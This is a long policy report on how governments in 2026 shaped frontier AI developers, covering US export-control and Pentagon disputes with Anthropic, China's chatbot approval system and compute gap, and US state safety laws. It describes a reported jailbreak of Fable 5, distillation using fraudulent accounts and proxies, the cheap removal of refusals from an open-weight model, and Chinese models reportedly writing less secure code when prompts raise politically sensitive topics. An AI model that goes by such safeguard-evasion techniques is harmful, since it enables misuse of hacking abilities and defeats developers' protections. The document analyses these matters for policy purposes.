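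CAISI still assesses AI models, and in July it published an assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. Its mandate had already shifted towards national security before the executive order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The order gives the most sensitive part of that national security work to another body.

Trump nearly didn't sign the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had planned to sign it on 21 May and that the White House had invited leading AI executives. He postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell writes that Trump had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry.

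Mitchell describes the order the president signed in June as scaled back. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, finds it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and Lennett agrees. A comparison of the texts seems better evidence than Mitchell's description, unless Politico's draft had already been revised. If Pompilio and Lennett are right, the industry's objections delayed the order by 12 days but changed little in it, perhaps because a voluntary system already gave developers most of what they wanted.

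### How the voluntary system has worked

The agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the framework, but on 26 June a competitor of Anthropic's announced that it had already shown the government what its next models could do. It said it would release them first to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

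This is fairly good evidence of influence, since the company itself said that the government had asked for the limited release. The request delayed public access by some weeks, though there is no sign that it changed the models.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September followed a similar order. Approved American organisations received the model, but AISI did not have access before release. It is hard to tell how much the new framework contributed to this, or how many models the NSA has designated, because the criteria are classified. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Office, whose powers are set out in a published law.

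Developers also had reason to doubt how voluntary the system was. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two models that Anthropic had already released. RUSI calls the restriction a reminder that the government can also command what developers offer voluntarily.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its most advanced technology, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it to hack. Mythos 5, which was for selected organisations, had fewer restrictions.

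Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. This applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The rule was so disruptive because it relied on nationality. A company can block connections from other countries fairly easily, but it can't tell from a Chicago internet address whether a user is American. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones available.

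The letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers had supposedly used the jailbreak to access the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. If so, the government had good reason to worry, because anyone with an account might have been able to do the same.

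Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak.

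Anthropic also pointed out that the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that probably no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

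Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. A weak demonstration also does not prove that a technique is harmless, because someone who finds minor flaws in one program may find serious ones in another. But if GPT-5.5, a rival's model, could do the same work without a jailbreak, removing Fable 5 from the market would have done little to protect anyone.

The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block dangerous releases. It wanted a law to set out the process, with clear rules and technical evidence, and complained that this letter had neither.

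The government retreated in stages. Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company heads at the G7 summit in France, and afterwards said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. RUSI mentions reports that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in an AI model is. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

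A new safeguard and further government tests followed. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew all the restrictions, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days before it became unavailable for 18 days.

### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The government can send one without first publishing a general rule, so it can act within hours.

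According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce temporarily control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown sees several weaknesses in this. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had covered only model weights, which a foreign buyer could copy and keep, but customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights.

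Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

The letter's geographical reach was also unusual. The power concerning military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, so even a Canadian hospital needed a licence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter annulled.

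The government's case had some merit. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about these models' hacking abilities supports the finding of a security risk, and courts often defer to the executive on such matters. But eighteen days gave a court very little time to settle the question, and Anthropic complied at once instead of waiting for a ruling. A government can therefore have a good deal of influence through a power that a court might reject after a full trial, provided it doesn't need the restriction to last.

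### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and by January 2026 its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human decision.

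Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met its concern.

The Pentagon mainly objected to giving a supplier a veto over the department. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Amodei on 24 February that the company's worries were understandable, but that no vendor would ever have one. This is a reasonable principle for an elected government, since it would be alarming if a company could decide which wars the United States may fight. But customers routinely accept conditions from suppliers, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company if it disliked Anthropic's conditions.

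Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

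Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The ban on dealings was much more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic was spending billions on computing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars if thousands of defence contractors had to stop buying Claude.

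### Two laws and two judgments

On 3 March Hegseth made the supply-chain label official under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the label under one law in a federal court in California and under the other in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | California | Blocks the government's ban while the case continues |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the other label |
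| 27 August | California | Finds the ban and the first label unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the other label by two votes to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but sided with the Pentagon. It gave more weight to the dangers of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict" than to the financial risk to one company (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

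Judge Lin examined the evidence in more detail and found it unconvincing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company also couldn't see the military's prompts or enforce its usage rules by technical means.

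The government eventually dropped its claim about a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized the Pentagon in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond and exceeded their powers under the first law. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and it didn't authorize Hegseth to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

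Michael's own emails weakened the government's position. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a danger to national security, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

The second law, passed in 2018, has a broader definition that covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, with no bad intention required. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its explanation matches other accounts of the ruling.

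On this reading, the lack of a backdoor was not decisive, because Anthropic determines how each new version of Claude behaves during training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what it does, regardless of its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

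The different laws therefore explain only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the first law, but the courts disagreed about why Hegseth had acted against the same company on the same day. Lin's finding seems better supported for the wider ban, because Hegseth's and Trump's announcements went far beyond Pentagon contracts and dwelt on the company's politics. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, since the two sides had failed to agree on a contract.

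Under the majority's reading of the law, however, any AI developer that insists on a restriction the Pentagon dislikes could count as a supply-chain risk, because every developer shapes its models through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised this concern in her dissent. She thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

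### After the rulings

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain for now. But according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Lin's judgment remained in effect after the September ruling, so the broader ban on doing business with Anthropic is not in force.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right about the second label, over which Lin had no jurisdiction.

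On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. Morse notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's judgment also make a rehearing more likely.

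### What the government got

The Commerce Department got its way within hours, while the Pentagon failed to move Anthropic after months of pressure.

| | Pentagon dispute | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Claude for all lawful military uses | No foreign access to two models until it was satisfied they were safe |
| What it used | Its contracts, then supply-chain law | Export-control law |
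| Anthropic's response | Gave up most restrictions, refused the last two and sued | Complied at once, under protest |
| What changed | The Pentagon moved to other suppliers | Everyone lost both models, some for 18 days; a new safeguard came before their return |
| What probably would have happened otherwise | The Pentagon might have changed supplier anyway | Fable 5 would have stayed on sale |

The difference is mainly that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, which a company with many other customers could survive, whereas Commerce could make it illegal to go on serving those other customers. Commerce also asked for less, because switching a model off is temporary, whereas Anthropic regarded its two remaining restrictions as part of why it existed.

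The Pentagon had most of its influence on Anthropic before it made any threats. As an ordinary customer, it had persuaded the company to permit nearly everything it wanted, including offensive hacking. The ultimatum and the label got it nothing more from Anthropic, but they may have had more effect on other developers. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. OpenAI must have been negotiating already, so the ban probably didn't cause the deal, but it did show OpenAI what could happen if it later refused the Pentagon.

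The new safeguard is the change to a model that the government most plausibly caused. If Anthropic added it in response to the reported jailbreak, the letter probably at least sped it up, since the company had maintained on 12 June that its existing safeguards were good enough. How much the safeguard improved safety depends on whether Anthropic was right that the jailbreak revealed no capabilities that other models didn't already have.

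The letter also had effects that the government is unlikely to have wanted. Americans lost access to models that the rule was meant to restrict only for foreigners, and allied governments gained another argument for sovereign AI.

### What set the limits

Courts limited the Pentagon much more than they limited Commerce. They stopped it from turning a contract dispute into a boycott, and they blocked several civilian agencies' orders to stop using Claude. But they never required the Pentagon itself to take Claude back. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose another supplier, and by June it had done so. According to MeriTalk, Michael estimated that the department had completed about two thirds of its move to competitors, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption.

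That estimate suggests that the military depended on Claude only temporarily. The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately in February, which is why Trump allowed six months for the change and Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying it. But the Pentagon could leave eventually because a few other companies offered comparable models. Without those rivals, Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position.

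Mythos was harder to replace. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the NSA had begun to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was therefore relying on Anthropic's best hacking model while treating the company as a security risk. In June, critical infrastructure operators were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The government was evidently reluctant to deprive its own defenders of the model for long, which probably weakened its bargaining position with Anthropic.

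The government's limited technical knowledge also weakened its position. It could not substantiate the backdoor claim, and Anthropic says officials produced no written evidence of the jailbreak when they sent the June letter. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why those tests were inadequate.

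Officials still acted despite their ignorance. Lutnick's letter took effect without a public technical justification, and the D.C. Circuit did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. The weakness of the evidence mattered only when a judge demanded to see it or when officials had to decide which restrictions were worth keeping.

The NSA's new tests could help. If officials had measured Fable 5's abilities themselves, they would have depended less on a report from another company and could have compared the model with GPT-5.5 before sending the letter. But the test results will be classified, so if the government uses them to restrict another model, the developer may find it even harder to show that the officials are wrong.

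## China: strong political direction with scarce chips

The US government had to defend its treatment of Anthropic in two courts, while China's leaders meet far less open resistance from AI companies. They also have a national AI strategy and wide legal authority to carry it out. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But China can't get enough of the best chips, so China is a good test of whether authority and will can make up for that shortage.

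### How a public AI service gets approved

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to research, a company's internal use of AI or services offered only abroad. Chatham House describes China's approach as driven by security, including the stability of the regime, though the measures also include a commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security".

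If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the developer needs approval before launch:

1. The developer assesses its own model against a national technical standard.
2. It sends the results to its local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords.
3. Officials question the model themselves and may ask for changes.
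4. If they are satisfied, the national CAC adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number.

The standard requires the developer to have at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 services that had completed this process by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 apps that call an approved model had completed an easier registration with a local office. Each app must display the name and number of the model it uses, which helps officials trace an unwelcome answer to the company responsible.

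Since September 2025, the government has also required companies to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in very general terms to supporting AI research and monitoring AI risks.

### What the authorities have refused or changed

The CAC publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders don't know how many services have failed. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou that had failed its first review without getting a clear reason. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

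Officials also intervene after products launch. In June 2025 the CAC said it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse.

Foreign companies face the same system. ChatGPT does not operate in China, which Chatham House links to concerns about the output of foreign models. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

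The Chinese government regulates a market that Chinese developers can hardly leave, which probably gives it more influence over the content of AI answers than any Western government has. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and the company would have no obvious commercial reason to make it do so without pressure from the state. This influence doesn't require advanced chips.

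### Cyberattacks and loss of control

A model can pass these tests and still be dangerous. The technical standard lists 31 risks, mostly kinds of harmful content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of people's rights. It has no separate entry for AI-run cyberattacks or loss of control, and officials' questions to a chatbot about topics such as Taiwan don't test whether it can hack into a bank.

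Export rules address severe risks more directly. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, while the ministry took comments on the draft. Xie and Huang report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesman said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

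Other parts of the draft are more about protecting national assets. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what the government calls "core data", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Export controls do not stop a Chinese company from developing a dangerous model or using it at home. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and makes licences almost automatic for new open-weight releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The new system evidently did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far, on 4 November.

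Beijing had considered stricter measures than those in the October draft. The Straits Times reported that commerce officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and July to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. They also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Some officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. It is unclear why the October draft was milder, but its treatment of open releases suggests that Beijing values the spread of Chinese models more than it fears their misuse.

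### American chip controls and China's answers

In October 2022 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States blocked those versions too in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but soon reversed its decision. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

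Beijing was wary of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of them, the H20, and in September it reportedly told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop buying another. A year later, Chinese buyers were still avoiding American chips even where licences existed, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026).

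This is fairly strong evidence of strategic will. To create a market for Chinese chips, above all Huawei's, the government gave up computing power that its companies wanted. It may also have been holding out for a better offer from Washington, but that would still have meant accepting a shortage in the meantime.

But political will did not make Huawei's chips as good as Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The company could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia.

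Hart also reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the ministry is counting 16-bit calculations, as is usual, its target is about 10 million H100-equivalents. That is well below the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide in its 2026 report.

Huawei cannot use the most advanced foreign factories, and Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. So for now, China can't offer other governments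 large numbers of chips in return for cooperation, as the United States did with the UAE.

### How large the compute gap is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs and calculated how much heat they could remove. From this they estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips that power would support. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had too little cooling for modern AI chips.

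Horinger, probably one of China's largest AI data centres, has an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large.

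Chinese developers also have other sources of computing power.

| Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| In operation at Horinger | 81,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI's median estimate) | 660,000 |
| All the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Rented by Chinese companies from data centres abroad in 2026 | 1 million |
| At Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |

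The third figure is Cottier and Bye's estimate of 907,000 chips multiplied by each chip's performance, about three quarters of an H100's. Together, those chips would not match one American data centre. The figure for rented chips comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If these estimates are roughly right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei had provided with its main AI chip by the spring.

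The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is important because, until then, the American controls had affected where Chinese companies got their computing power more than whether they could get it.

### Why the capability gap is so much smaller

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from these numbers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days on 3 December.

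The lag has not clearly widened under the chip controls. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Part of the explanation is that the gap in chips is measured as a ratio and the gap in models as a length of time. Last year's model takes so much less compute to reproduce that a competitor with far fewer chips can be only a little behind.

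A rough calculation shows how far this goes. World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about 2.8-fold a year. Together these make a leader's current advantage worth a factor of about 9.2 for each year of delay. A follower with 1/*R* of the leader's computing power should therefore be *L* years behind, where

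*9.2<sup>L</sup> = R.*

| Comparison | Ratio *R* | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese shares of AI compute added since 2022 | 7 | 11 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 14 months |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's | 25 | 17 months |

So even a 25-fold disadvantage in chips should put China only about a year and a half behind. But the measured lag is three months, which would fit a disadvantage of less than twofold. That difference is too large to ignore, although the calculation is crude because it assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training.

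Smuggled and rented chips partly explain how Chinese companies nearly match American models despite the chip shortage. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, and the rest is divided among several competing developers and many experiments. A Chinese company can therefore come close to one American model without having as much computing power as the whole American industry.

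Another reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had done this on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The developers reportedly used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. Distillation saves a follower much of the work of discovery, but it helps less with overtaking the leader.

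The gap may also be wider than the index suggests, because American companies have unreleased models and an average score can hide particular weaknesses. In July the British and American testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting recently discovered software flaws. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of the tasks on average. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, caution that benchmarks reflect the period in which they were made, so a single set of them is a poor measure of progress over several years. They still judge Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

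Authority and will therefore helped China make better use of the chips it had, but much of its success relied on American chips and models. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) argues that Washington and American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, and expects the American lead to grow to about nine months. Such growth would be good evidence that these three channels mattered more than Beijing's direction. If the lead stays near three months through 2027, Chinese engineers and Huawei will deserve more of the credit.

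### Chinese models inside American companies

Open-weight models let China extend its reach without exporting chips, since foreign users run them on their own hardware. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that run Chinese models this way. The Republican chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

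Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

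The committees argue that this dependence is deliberate. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers offer low prices while losing money.

However, the companies' own evidence suggests that their dependence would be fairly easy to end. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A telephone company with Huawei masts across Montana could not have switched that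 quickly.

Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but they are probably right about costs. Cheap Chinese models limit what American developers can charge, and they give foreign governments an alternative if Washington cuts them off. These effects may be the most important influence China gets from the models, and they weaken American leverage even if nobody in Beijing gives an order.

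### What control remains after a download

Airbnb has its own copy of Qwen, so nobody in Beijing can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. China's proposed export rules reflect this difference by covering transfers of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through an app or programming interface. In the second case, the model stays with a Chinese company, which the government can order to cut off access.

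A government can still influence a downloaded model through the training it required. If developers trained a model to avoid certain subjects to comply with Chinese rules, a copy in California may avoid them too. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. It is hard to tell whether anyone intended this, and a company that doesn't know about such behaviour can't easily correct it.

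Users of open-weight models can remove behaviour they know about. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released a model that refused about 95% of harmful requests in tests. Testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, using computing power costing an estimated $4,400. A safety rule that China imposes on open-weight models therefore protects against careless users but not determined ones.

Beijing also controls whether Chinese developers release the weights of new models. Downloaded models become outdated quickly, so a threat to stop releasing new ones could worry companies that rely on them. But on 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China stopped releasing weights now, American users would initially lose about three months of progress. The threat would have been stronger before Ergo, when the best American open-weight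 model ranked tenth in a comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

The user's government may have more influence than the developer's at this stage. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure, and creating a standard for tracing a model's origin. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a broader ban in the summer and decided against it. Such rules can change which models law-abiding companies use, though a renamed and modified model would be hard to identify.

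China's AI rules do little to stop criminals. In September and October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither China's approval system for chatbots nor South Korea's AI law gave regulators a way to stop such an attack.

Efforts to prevent this kind of misuse are most effective before a developer releases the weights. The committees cite an unnamed American developer who said Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public five months earlier. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed that the government review advanced models before open release and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Beijing has the authority to do this and would need testers rather than more chips. However,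 its October draft would instead license most open releases almost automatically.

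## American states, voters, companies and campaigners

California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and it can pass laws that bind them. It cannot keep a chatbot off the market until its officials are satisfied, as China's internet regulator can. It also has no say over chip exports and few officials who have examined a frontier model. Voters, companies and campaigners also hold resources that don't depend on running a country, including building permits, money and persuasion.

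### Three state laws built on one template

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

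These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping human control. Developers must also publish a report before releasing each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

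The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how the state checks compliance. The comparison below is based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
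| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
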